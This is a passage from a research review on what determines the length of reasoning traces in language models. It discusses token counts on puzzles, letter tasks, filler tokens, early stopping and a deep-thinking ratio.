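Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models were avoiding long answers. A written Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 10 tokens per move, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 disks exceed the token limit. Accuracy collapsed at around 8 disks, where the answer takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't be the reason. In one replication, a model stopped partway through a solution "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

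If Lawsen is right, the traces shrink out of habit. A model that has learned to abbreviate long lists will do so even when it has room to write them in full.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, pointed out that small errors build up. A model that makes each move correctly 99.99% of the time has only a 44% chance of getting through the 8,191 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks. This helps explain why accuracy collapses on long puzzles, but not why the traces get shorter.

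In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models made mistakes long before length could matter. With 10 disks, which need 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 100. They also accepted a criticism from Lawsen about a second puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. The original tests included unsolvable versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and the revision left these out.

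Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation that models avoid long answers. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long. Tokens per request still rose with the number of disks, then fell from about 8 disks on, as the model began to fail. Reluctance to write long lists can't be the whole explanation, at least for this model, though the researchers ran only ten trials of each size.

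In River Crossing, token use matched the demands of the problem much more closely. The model used the most tokens with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves are legal and it failed most often. With 100 pairs and a boat for four, it solved the puzzle reliably and used far fewer tokens, even though the solution was much longer. If the model had a fixed habit of writing more on bigger puzzles, it would have used more tokens with 100 pairs than with four or five.

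Shojaee and colleagues also trace the behaviour of the models they tested to training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. They suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the model had few solutions to learn from. They did not measure how scarce these puzzles are, and River Crossing's tighter rules could also explain the difference.

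Failure does not always shorten a trace. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini work on the Tower of Hanoi in conversation, token use stayed high on puzzles the models couldn't solve, because they often moved disks back and forth endlessly. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models on problems with whole-number answers. When the problems were too large for the models, the median trace was about 2,100 tokens for correct answers, 2,700 for wrong ones and 6,400 when the model gave no answer. Nearly all the traces without an answer ended only because they reached the token limit.

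## Does rarity or extra work explain the second-letter gap?

No single explanation fits all of o1's token counts. The table shows how many tokens each explanation predicts for the rare variant of a pair, compared with the common variant, and how many o1 used.

| Pair | Rarity | Hidden letters | Demands of the problem | Habit | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First- and second-letter acronyms | More | More | More, if spelling out counts as work | Same | Far more |
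| Ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12 | More | Same | Same or slightly fewer | Same | Far more |
| Pig Latin and its "-uv" version | More | Same | Same | Same | About the same |
| Temperature formula and (7/5)x + 31 | More | Same | Same | Same | About the same |
| Alphabetical and reverse order | More | Same | Same | Same | About the same |

The habit column is based on the assumption that a model learns one typical length for each kind of problem, so both variants of a pair get the same length. If trace length instead depends on distance from the training data, as Palod and colleagues argue, the prediction for habit would be "more" in every row, the same as for rarity.

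Rarity is right in only two rows, but those are the two that show a gap, and no other explanation predicts both. Hidden letters and the demands of the problem are right in four rows, but three of those show no difference, and an explanation gets such a row right by default if it gives no reason to expect a gap. The rows with a gap are therefore more informative.

### Ciphers and linear functions

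The two ciphers are the best evidence for rarity as the explanation, because they use the same procedure and, as McCoy and colleagues note, the rarer one is no more complex.

Counting in the wrong direction gives the right letter only at a shift of 13. At 12, a model that tries both directions or stops to check will use extra tokens for a reason unrelated to rarity. Shifts of 3 and 2 would make a cleaner pair because direction matters for both. A shift of 2 also takes fewer steps, but it is less common online than a shift of 3, which is one of the three most common. If a model used more tokens at 2 than at 3, rarity would be the most likely reason.

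Later work has compared reasoning models' accuracy across shifts, not their token counts. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a way of generating better task instructions, which helped most on ciphers with uncommon shifts. The paper suggests that the instructions reminded models to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. Wrapping can't explain o1's gap, because decoding requires it for 13 letters at a shift of 13 and for 12 letters at a shift of 12.

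The linear functions are the clearest evidence against a general rule that rarer tasks take more tokens, because o1 used almost the same number on the common temperature formula and the rare function. Rarity did make a large difference to the accuracy of GPT-4, an older model that answered directly. In *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 got 33% of problems right with the temperature formula and none with the rare function. When the researchers changed the inputs so that both functions had the same answers, the scores were 44% and zero.

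These results fit together if a rare variant takes extra tokens only when the common one has a shortcut from memory, as Prabhakar and colleagues suggest for the shift of 13. o1 may have memorized that cipher's letter pairs (A with N, B with O), and it may be able to read off first letters almost directly. Memory helps less with the temperature formula, because the inputs were random whole numbers from 0 to 999 and few web pages convert 328 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting and Pig Latin have to be worked out in either version.

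This account fits all five pairs only because it was made to fit them. But it leads to a new prediction that a model should use fewer tokens on the temperature formula than on (7/5)x + 31 when the inputs are familiar temperatures such as 0, 20, 37 and 100.

### What the acronym pair leaves open

The acronym lists that o1 received had matching answers across the two variants, which leaves task frequency and letter position as possible causes of the gap. Unusual or longer words can't explain it, because the words for both variants came from the same pool of common words, each with seven letters and two tokens in GPT-4's tokeniser.

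Matching the answers removed the effect of answer rarity, which was real but fairly small. On first-letter acronyms, GPT-4 scored 76% when the answer was a common word such as STOPPED and 67% when it was a rare one such as GAMELIN. Asking for second letters instead of first letters lowered its score from 76% to 3%.

For sorting, the researchers did separate the effect of frequency from the difficulty of the task. Reverse order might be harder however often a model has seen it, so they also had GPT-4 sort numbers. Mentions of ascending and descending order are about equally common in web text, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending. For words, alphabetical order is far more common than the reverse, and GPT-4 scored 80% on alphabetical and 32% on reverse. Reversing an order is evidently not hard in itself. The acronym pair has no such control, but testing it on words that are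 already spelled out could provide one.

### Second letters as a lookup

*Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) proved that a BAPO can find the item at a given position by attending to a single token, with no summary of the earlier text.

Picking a second letter is this kind of lookup once the letters are visible, and a seven-word acronym takes seven separate lookups. Under the theory, the task needs no reasoning tokens even if the words aren't spelled out. The seven words make only 14 tokens, so a BAPO that can attend to 14 tokens can work out every letter from the whole list at once.

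That leaves getting letters out of tokens and keeping track of positions, two difficulties that real models have and a BAPO doesn't. Position should be a minor problem because the second letter is so near the start of a word, so the extra work more likely comes from letters being hidden inside tokens. For this pair, the demands of the problem add little to the hidden-letter explanation, and the main choice is between hidden letters and rarity.

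### Quick guesses and repeated checks

A model might also use extra tokens because its first guess is wrong. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *The First Impression Problem* that a reasoning model forms a quick guess when it reads a question and keeps rechecking if its reasoning leads to a different answer. To measure the guess, they had models answer each question 64 times without a reasoning trace.

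One of their tasks was counting a given letter in a word, with the questions in Chinese. They split the questions in half by how far the quick guesses were from the model's final answer. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 557 tokens when the guesses were close and 736 when they were far off, or 32% more. The increases for two other models were 21% and 30%. Within a task, the models used about the same number of tokens to reach their first answer regardless of how far off the guesses were, so the extra text came after that answer.

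To test the cause directly, the researchers also deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a 14-billion-weight model had reached an answer, so that the model could no longer refer back to it. On letter counting in English, the average trace fell from 541 tokens to 453, while accuracy hardly changed (93.8% and 93.2%). In the original runs, the model first reached an answer after about 259 tokens, so it wrote more than half the trace after that point.

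If o1 works in a similar way, its quick guesses may often be right for first letters and nearly always wrong for second letters, as GPT-4's scores of 76% and 3% suggest. It would then recheck its second-letter answers far more often, which would explain long traces with almost no errors. But either rarity or hidden letters could make the quick guess wrong, so this doesn't show which is the cause. The linear functions also count against this idea, because GPT-4's direct answers were right a third of the time for the common function and never for the rare one, yet o1 used about as many tokens on both.

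The study does suggest a useful measurement for models with open traces, namely where the first complete answer appears. Spelling out should add tokens before that point, and rechecking should add them after it.

### Where rarity and habit part

The rarity and habit explanations are hard to tell apart because both can predict longer traces on unfamiliar tasks. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reaches the same conclusion as Palod and colleagues about unfamiliar problems, but uses the same maze setting, so it adds little independent support.

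The two explanations differ on whether the extra tokens are a sign of difficulty. Making the problems harder until the model starts making mistakes could test this. When McCoy and colleagues did this with ciphers, o1 was less accurate on the rarer one, so its extra tokens there did accompany difficulty. They did not make the acronyms harder, but much longer lists might produce enough mistakes for a comparison. If accuracy fell sooner for second letters than for first letters, the second-letter task would be harder for the model, but if it fell equally for both, habit would better explain the extra tokens.

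### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would start with two lists of words and ask for both the first and the second letters of each:

| | Answer is a word | Answer is not a word |
|---|---|---|
| First letters | cloud, apple, trunk: CAT | scold, camel, otter: SCO |
| Second letters | scold, camel, otter: CAT | cloud, apple, trunk: LPR |

Comparing cells within a row shows the effect of answer probability, and comparing cells within a column shows the effect of asking for a different letter. Each list appears once in each row and once in each column, so differences between the lists cancel out on average. SCO is easier to pronounce than LPR and may be more probable, so a full version would need many lists and an estimate of each answer's probability. McCoy and colleagues made such estimates with GPT-2, an older language model.

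The experiment should also include third and last letters. For "scold, camel, otter", these give OMT and DLR, which should be compared with the first-letter answer, SCO, because none of the three is a word. A model may have seen the last-letter version more often than the second-letter version, because joining the last letters of words is a known test in research on step-by-step prompting.

The most important addition is a version with the words already spelled out, such as "s c o l d, c a m e l, o t t e r", because it separates hidden letters from rarity. The explanations predict:

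| Comparison | Rarity | Hidden letters | Demands of the problem | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is not a word, compared with a word | More tokens | No change | No change | No change |
| Third letters compared with second | Little change | Same or more | Slightly more | Little change |
| Last letters compared with second | Fewer, if more familiar | Probably fewer | About the same | Little change |
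| First–second gap when words are spelled out | Stays | Closes | Nearly closes | Stays |
| First–second gap with longer words | Little change | Grows | Grows | Little change |
| Accuracy on much longer lists | Falls sooner for second letters | Falls sooner for second letters | Falls sooner for second letters | Falls equally |

The rarity column includes the effect of improbable answers, which follows from the same argument about next-word prediction. The habit column assumes that the model has learned to write more when asked for unusual letters. Without that assumption, the habit explanation predicts no gap.

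More than one explanation may be partly right, so the size of the remaining gap matters as well as whether it closes. The share of the gap due to hidden letters is roughly:

share = 1 − (gap with spelled-out words ÷ gap with ordinary words)

In an invented example, a model given ordinary words uses a median of 200 tokens for first letters and 500 for second letters. With spelled-out words, it uses 220 and 280. The gap falls from 300 tokens to 60, so hidden letters account for about 80% of it. The comparison uses gaps because spelled-out words make the question longer, which could lengthen the traces for both first and second letters.

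The model should answer each question many times, with the effort setting fixed and outside tools switched off, since a short program can pick out any letter. Medians are better than averages here because a few runaway traces can distort an average. To see how many runs are needed, suppose that token counts for one list have a standard deviation of 150. With 25 runs of each version, the difference between the two medians has a standard error of about

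1.25 × 150 × √(2/25) ≈ 53 tokens

if the counts follow a bell curve. Spelling out seven words of seven letters takes 49 letter tokens, so one pair of lists could easily miss a gap of that size. Averaging over 100 pairs would reduce the error to about 5 tokens.

Even this design changes task frequency only by changing the request, so researchers would have to change the training to vary frequency alone. They could train one of two copies of an open model on thousands of second-letter acronyms made from spelled-out words. That copy would become familiar with the task but get no practice at finding letters in words that aren't spelled out. If its traces for ordinary words became much shorter than the other copy's, familiarity would explain a large part of the gap.

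### Parts of the experiment that exist

No published study seems to have counted reasoning tokens while varying the letter position, but researchers have run several parts of the experiment. The cipher study by Prabhakar and colleagues is the closest in method. They put task frequency, the number of steps and answer probability into a single regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. They measured accuracy and used models without reasoning training, but the same analysis would work for acronyms with the number of tokens as the outcome.

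*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) includes a task that could serve as a template. The model receives a list of names and must return the letter at a certain position in each. The worked examples use the first, second and fourth letters. The answers are letters separated by spaces, such as "l a i", so changing the position doesn't change whether the answer is a familiar word.

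The effect of a letter's position may vary a lot between models. When Uzan and Pinter asked models to find the first occurrence of a letter in a word, accuracy fell as the letter appeared later, with a correlation of −0.54 for DeepSeek-V3 but only −0.17 for GPT-4o. If hidden letters cause the extra tokens, R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, might use noticeably more tokens on third letters than on second letters, while a model whose knowledge of letters is closer to GPT-4o's might use hardly any more.

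## Are the extra tokens needed for the right answer?

o1 got nearly all of the second-letter acronyms right, but it might have done as well with fewer tokens. To find out whether a model needs its trace, researchers have to remove it, shorten it or replace it, and see whether accuracy falls. No published study seems to have done this with second-letter acronyms. The nearest is a 2026 test of letter counting, in which six recent models answered the same questions with reasoning on and off.

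### Counting letters with reasoning off

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) studied whether nudges such as a preselected product influence AI agents that shop online, and whether reasoning protects them. To check that the reasoning setting had a real effect, they first gave the models behind the agents five counting questions, in a test described in an appendix. Each model answered each question 100 times with no reasoning and 100 times with high reasoning, which made 6,000 calls in total. The models had no tools, and only the final answer counted.

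| Question | Right answer | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| r in "raspberry" | 3 | 81.8% | 100% |
| w in "waspbewwy" | 3 | 53.0% | 96.8% |
| w in "raspberry" | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| s in "laspbelly" | 1 | 77.8% | 100% |
| b in "baspbebbby" | 5 | 89.0% | 99.8% |
| All five | | 80.3% | 99.3% |

A model may have memorised the answer for "raspberry", but not for the invented words. Reasoning helped most on "waspbewwy", where GPT-5.4 went from 0 to 100 correct answers out of 100. No model did worse with reasoning on any question.

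GPT-5.4 evidently needed extra text for "waspbewwy", but not for every invented word. With reasoning off, it was right 99 times out of 100 on "laspbelly" and 90 times on "baspbebbby", and it hardly ever spelled out the words. It is unclear why "waspbewwy" was so much harder. Asking each question 100 times gives precise results for these five questions, but five are too few to show how often a model needs to reason about letters in general.

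### Spelling in the answer instead of the trace

A model can still write out its working in the visible answer when reasoning is turned off. Halimeh and colleagues therefore checked both the answers and the traces in all 6,000 responses for spelling out.

| Model | Answers that spelled out the word, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
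| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.4% | 32.6% | 96.0% | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 76.8% | 100% | 88.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 67.8% | 74.0% | 100% | 283.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.0% | 100% | 100% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.0% | 98.6% | 100% | 278 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not reported |

With reasoning off, the two Claude models usually spelled out the word in their answers and were right every time, so hidden reasoning could not improve their accuracy. The OpenAI models answered in one short sentence, and reasoning made them much more accurate. With reasoning on, they spelled out most words in the trace and none in the answer. Across all six models, the share of visible answers that spelled out the word barely changed (59.4% with reasoning off and 56.4% with it on), but the share of responses that spelled it out in either the trace or the answer rose from 59.4% to 94.0%.

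For the Claude models, the setting mainly changed where they did the letter-by-letter work. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the extra tokens in its answer, so someone who looked only at its hidden reasoning might wrongly conclude that it counted letters without them. To find out whether it needs those tokens, researchers would have to prevent it from spelling in either place, which this test did not do.

Models that already spelled out the words more often generally gained less from reasoning, but Halimeh and colleagues slightly overstate the pattern when they call the relationship almost perfectly inverse. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite spelled out words far more often than GPT-5.4 and still gained slightly more, 26.0 percentage points against 23.2.

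The median token counts do not show which models did more work. The two Gemini models used about three times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5.4, and all three got every question right. But the counts leave out the visible answer, where the Gemini models often spelled out the word again. The companies also split text into tokens differently, and each token takes more computation in a larger model. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest count but was the only one of the four to make mistakes with reasoning on, so its count may be low partly because it failed to do some of the work.

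All four medians are well above the roughly 20 tokens it takes to spell out one of these nine- or ten-letter words, even with separators. The rest of the trace may restate the question or check the count, and a model might not need all of that.

### Banning "wait"

One way to cut the surplus is to stop a model from writing the words that introduce another check. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, made a list of such words, including "wait", "hmm", "but" and "check". Whenever the model was about to pick a token, their software gave every token containing one of these words such a low score that the model would almost certainly pick something else. For comparison, they also used a prompt meant to make the model skip its reasoning. On two mathematics competitions, AMC 2023 and the harder AIME 2025, two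 of the models had these scores and average lengths:

| Model and test | Normal | Words banned | Prompted to skip reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AMC | 91.3%, 7,542 tokens | 95.5%, 5,267 tokens | 72.5%, 4,265 tokens |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 66.7%, 15,240 tokens | 68.0%, 10,548 tokens | 40.0%, 8,167 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B, AMC | 97.5%, 6,424 tokens | 96.7%, 5,560 tokens | 59.5%, 1,240 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 66.7%, 14,987 tokens | 64.4%, 12,930 tokens | 20.0%, 2,165 tokens |

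Banning the words removed between 13% and 31% of the tokens with little effect on accuracy. The prompt removed between 43% and 86%, but accuracy fell by 19 to 47 percentage points. The small differences in accuracy mean little. For example, QwQ-32B's gain on AIME is two more correct answers out of 150, because AIME has 30 problems and the researchers ran each five times.

The models still checked their work under the ban. In one example, Qwen3-32B derived the same algebra five times without the ban. With the words banned, it discarded a false solution and then quickly checked its answer in the original equations, and most of the tokens it saved were repetition.

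Smaller models trained to imitate a larger one depended more on these words. Wang and colleagues found that the ban lowered these models' scores by more than 12 percentage points on AIME 2025, but by much less on the easier AMC. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* also tested an imitation-trained model, with 1.5 billion weights, on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Penalising similar words removed about 1,000 tokens per response and hardly changed accuracy. Part of the reduction may come from breaking a loop, because inserting a single "wait" into a response made another "wait" about 100 times as likely over the next 20 tokens.

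*ReflCtrl* (2025) reduced checking by altering the vectors inside the network instead of banning words. This cut QwQ-32B's tokens by 32.4% on school-level mathematics and 20.9% on MATH500, and accuracy fell by less than 0.4 percentage points on both. *Reflection Steering* (2026) used a similar method and cut tokens by an average of 16.9% across six combinations of model and test.

*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) found the opposite. It identified the tokens whose internal vectors carried the most information about the right answer, many of which were words like "hmm" and "wait". Banning these tokens made models significantly worse at mathematics, while banning other tokens had little or no effect. The choice of words may explain the conflict. According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, the banned tokens also included "therefore", which usually introduces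 the next step of an argument, so banning it may remove steps of reasoning as well as checks.

The same word can also have different effects depending on where it appears. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability a model assigned to its answer and found that this probability tends to jump at some point in the trace. A "wait" before the jump usually led the model to reconsider or extend its reasoning, and a "wait" after it usually introduced a double check. Banning the word removes both kinds, so how much the ban reduces accuracy should depend on how often the model still has something to work out. That fits the results of *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), where suppressing such words often improved accuracy on general reasoning but had less consistent effects on mathematics.

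### Questions about what people believe

In some tasks, a longer trace doesn't seem to help. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. One test, HiToM, has questions about beliefs nested up to four deep, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks an object is.

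Reasoning models did better than comparable standard models on one of the tests, worse on another, and had mixed results on HiToM. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 on HiToM at the lowest effort setting and 0.693 at the highest. Qwen3-8B scored 0.558 with reasoning off and 0.481 with it on, but 0.706 when the researchers capped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens. The researchers conclude that long reasoning hurts performance on complex questions of this kind.

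The token limit may be a simpler explanation for part of this. Gong and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were mostly 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English, so many of them may have been cut off before reaching an answer. If so, forcing an answer at 1,500 tokens would help simply because the model always gave one.

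The study is therefore stronger evidence that long traces are often unnecessary for these tasks than that they do harm. Some written reasoning still helped. When Gong and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3, a standard model, to work step by step, its score on HiToM rose from 0.665 to 0.723.

### Stopping a trace early

Another test is to interrupt the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence of a trace. They added the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, then recorded what the model wrote next. They also recorded its answer before any reasoning. If the answers were C, C, B, B, B, for example, the reasoning after the first B didn't change the result.

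Qwen3-4B changed its answer during the trace on only 32% of questions. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. The average covers four kinds of task, and in one of them, choosing the right software tool for a request, the answer almost never changed.

Tokens after the last change of answer are easy to identify only once the trace is complete, because until then the model may change its answer again. The stopping rules that Datta and colleagues tried had to predict whether it would, and they saved about 500 tokens per question but lowered accuracy by 2%. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), which also relies on hindsight, found that in five models 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its final answer. Some of those tokens may have been useful, because a model can reach an answer, abandon it and come back to it.

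On harder questions, stopping early is expensive. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, interrupted Qwen3-14B on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question:

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| 512 | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 76.6% |
| No early stop | 76.8% |

Half the questions needed no reasoning tokens, and about a quarter needed some. Almost nothing was gained beyond 8,192 tokens.

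Carlon and colleagues also tested whether the content of the trace mattered. When they replaced a partial trace with one of the same length from another question, accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points. Shuffling the tokens of the original trace reduced accuracy less, perhaps because useful numbers and words were still there. The extra forward passes were not enough without text about the question.

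Telling the model how much to write had little effect on trace length. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-14B's median trace was about 3,740 tokens when the prompt announced a limit of 512, and 3,925 when the limit was 16,384. This fits the view that trace length is partly a habit, and it explains why researchers have to cut traces off themselves to test whether models need them.

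Carlon and colleagues stress that interrupting a model measures which answer is available at that point, but this doesn't show that the model has already settled on that answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) looked for early decisions inside a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. A quarter of the way through the trace, a probe predicted the final choice on multiple-choice questions only 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common choice. But just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject, a probe identified that option 79.4% of the time. The model's internal vectors seemed to reflect what it was about to write more than what it would finally choose. Boppana and colleagues had earlier found that answers could be read much sooner, so this may vary between models.

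### Tokens without content

Researchers use filler tokens, such as a row of dots, to separate the benefit of extra forward passes from the benefit of extra text. These tokens add forward passes but no useful text.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers with 34 million weights on a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of items with a few digits each, and the model must decide whether any three items add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, in the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three items do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

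On lists of 12 items, a model that had to answer at once was right 66% of the time, which was close to chance. With dots between the question and the answer, accuracy was 100%. The researchers describe how the network could do this. At each dot, one layer adds a different pair of items. The next layer checks whether a third item brings the sum to zero, and at the final position the network looks for a dot where this worked. The network can handle all the pairs at the same time, without having to write the results as text.

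Dots can't replace every kind of written reasoning. When a model writes down an intermediate result, that token enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so all the layers can build on it. When a model computes a result at a dot, later positions can use it only in the layers above the one where it appeared. Dots therefore allow more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of calculations that depend on one another. In theory, a transformer with a reasonable number of dots still can't solve problems outside a class called TC⁰, whereas one that writes out its steps can.

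The models also had to learn to use the dots, which was difficult. Half of the training examples showed the sums for all the pairs. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, those models did no better than models without dots. In nearly all runs, training on examples whose written steps depended on earlier steps didn't help either. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from filler on ordinary questions.

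Newer models can use filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 problems with filler before the answer and allowed no written reasoning:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements | 21% and 24% | 27% and 36% |
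| Name a letter in a word the model has to recall | 61% and 70% | 69% and 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% and 61% | 18% and 36% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, also benefited from filler when the researchers suppressed its normal reasoning trace, and it could write the filler itself. On the equations, its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots.

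When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the researchers could find the first number in the vectors at the early filler dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. To check that the model used this information, they took a simpler task with one fact and copied the vectors at the dots from one problem into another. In 13% of cases, the model then gave the answer to the problem the vectors came from. On the equations, the pattern looked more like the model's usual single-pass calculation, spread over more positions, than like a hidden version of written steps.

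Some of the benefit of filler may come from something other than extra calculation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, depending on the task and the kind of filler. With one Qwen3 model, a list of animals helped more than Fibonacci numbers at counting variables in a piece of code. In one multiplication test, filler still helped after the researchers blocked it from attending to the question. The model couldn't have been working on the problem at those positions, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how attention was spread over the text. The researchers also note that models don't perform as well with filler as with written reasoning.

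Second-letter acronyms should suit filler tokens fairly well, because the seven letters don't depend on one another. When Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4 write asterisks in place of decoded letters, it didn't help, but GPT-4 is older than the models that have since benefited from filler. It would be simple to repeat the test on a current model with second-letter acronyms. Comparing its accuracy when it writes a row of dots with its accuracy when it spells out the words would show whether it needs the written letters or only the extra forward passes.

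## Can a token count measure internal work?

o1 used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, but whether it did more work depends on what "work" means. It could mean the operations the network performed, the steps the problem needs, how hard the problem is for this particular model, or the progress the model made towards an answer. A token count tracks operations closely under some conditions, and progress hardly at all.

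### Operations, steps, difficulty and progress

For short traces from one model, the token count is a good measure of operations, as the arithmetic for CAT and LPR showed. It works badly for comparing different models, because each token takes more arithmetic in a larger network.

A token count can also be a poor measure of work within one model, when the model runs as an agent over many rounds of tool calls. A server can store and reuse its work on earlier tokens, but if the agent deletes old reasoning, the server has to process the text after the deletion again. *Think or Remember* (2026) priced the same recorded runs of a Qwen3 model, with identical tokens, in two ways. Deleting earlier reasoning cost 1.74 times as much as keeping it if the server reused its work on generated tokens, and 0.34 times as much if it reused nothing. This problem doesn't arise for a single acronym question,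 which has no earlier rounds.

A model usually writes more when a problem has more steps, but the number of tokens per step differs enormously between models. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Accuracy* with puzzles that describe several people, list a series of updates and ask about one person's final state. One update might be that everyone in the kitchen with a red hat puts on a scarf (an invented example). They defined a puzzle's workload as the number of conditions in all the updates, plus the number of changes made by the updates that affect the person asked about. The scarf update has two conditions and one change, so it adds 3 to the workload if it affects that person and 2 if it doesn't.

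Dividing the number of tokens by the workload gives a measure of verbosity. The average ranged from 13.7 tokens per unit of workload for the least verbose model to 127.0 for the most verbose. Kaiser and colleagues point out that workload is an external measure and doesn't capture computation inside the model.

A problem that takes many steps can still be easy for a particular model, because the model may already know the answer. Nous Research gave models famous logic puzzles and altered versions of them. In the original Monty Hall problem, there is a car behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, the host opens another, and the contestant decides whether to switch. An inverted version has two cars. Both versions take about the same number of steps to solve, but GPT-OSS-120B answered the original in a few sentences and wrote a long trace only for the inverted one. Across models,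 the original puzzles took the fewest tokens. This looks like an effect of familiarity, as the rarity explanation predicts for acronyms, but the evidence comes from very few puzzles. Changing the numbers in two competition mathematics problems barely changed the token counts.

Token counts are worst at measuring progress. In one published pair of traces, GPT-OSS-120B attempted the same geometry problem from the 2025 AIME twice. It got the right answer in 3,725 tokens on one attempt, but on the other it wrote 27,724 tokens, stopped without solving the problem and submitted a wrong number that it described as a placeholder.

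### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, published those two traces in support of a different measure. Their deep-thinking ratio is the share of generated tokens whose prediction settles only in the network's last layers. The idea is that the network settles on an easy token early and leaves the later layers little to change, whereas its prediction for a hard token keeps shifting. The calculation has four steps:

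1. Read a prediction from each layer. Normally the network converts only the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token. Here the researchers apply the same conversion to every layer's vector.
2. Measure the distance between each layer's prediction and the final one.
3. Find the layer where the prediction settles, which is the first one with a distance of 0.5 or less.
4. Count the tokens that settle at least 85% of the way through the network. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, so these are the tokens that settle in the last six.

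The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Here p is the layer's prediction, q is the final prediction, and H is entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. If the final prediction is certain of "13" and a layer is split evenly between "13" and "12", D is 0.31, so the token has already settled by that layer.

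For a trace of T tokens and a network of L layers, with cₜ as the layer where token t settles, the ratio is

deep-thinking ratio = (1/T) × Σₜ [cₜ ≥ 0.85 × L]

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the ratio by the trace length gives the number of late-settling tokens:

| Trace | Tokens | Ratio | Late-settling tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented long trace | 400 | 0.10 | 40 |
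| Invented short trace | 150 | 0.30 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, wrong answer | 27,724 | 0.139 | About 3,850 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, right answer | 3,725 | 0.190 | About 710 |

In the invented pair, the shorter trace contains slightly more late-settling tokens, so a plain token count would rank the two traces in the wrong order if those tokens were the real work. In the real pair, the failed trace has the lower ratio but more than five times as many late-settling tokens. The ratio therefore measures density, and a long trace with a low ratio can still contain more of whatever the late layers do.

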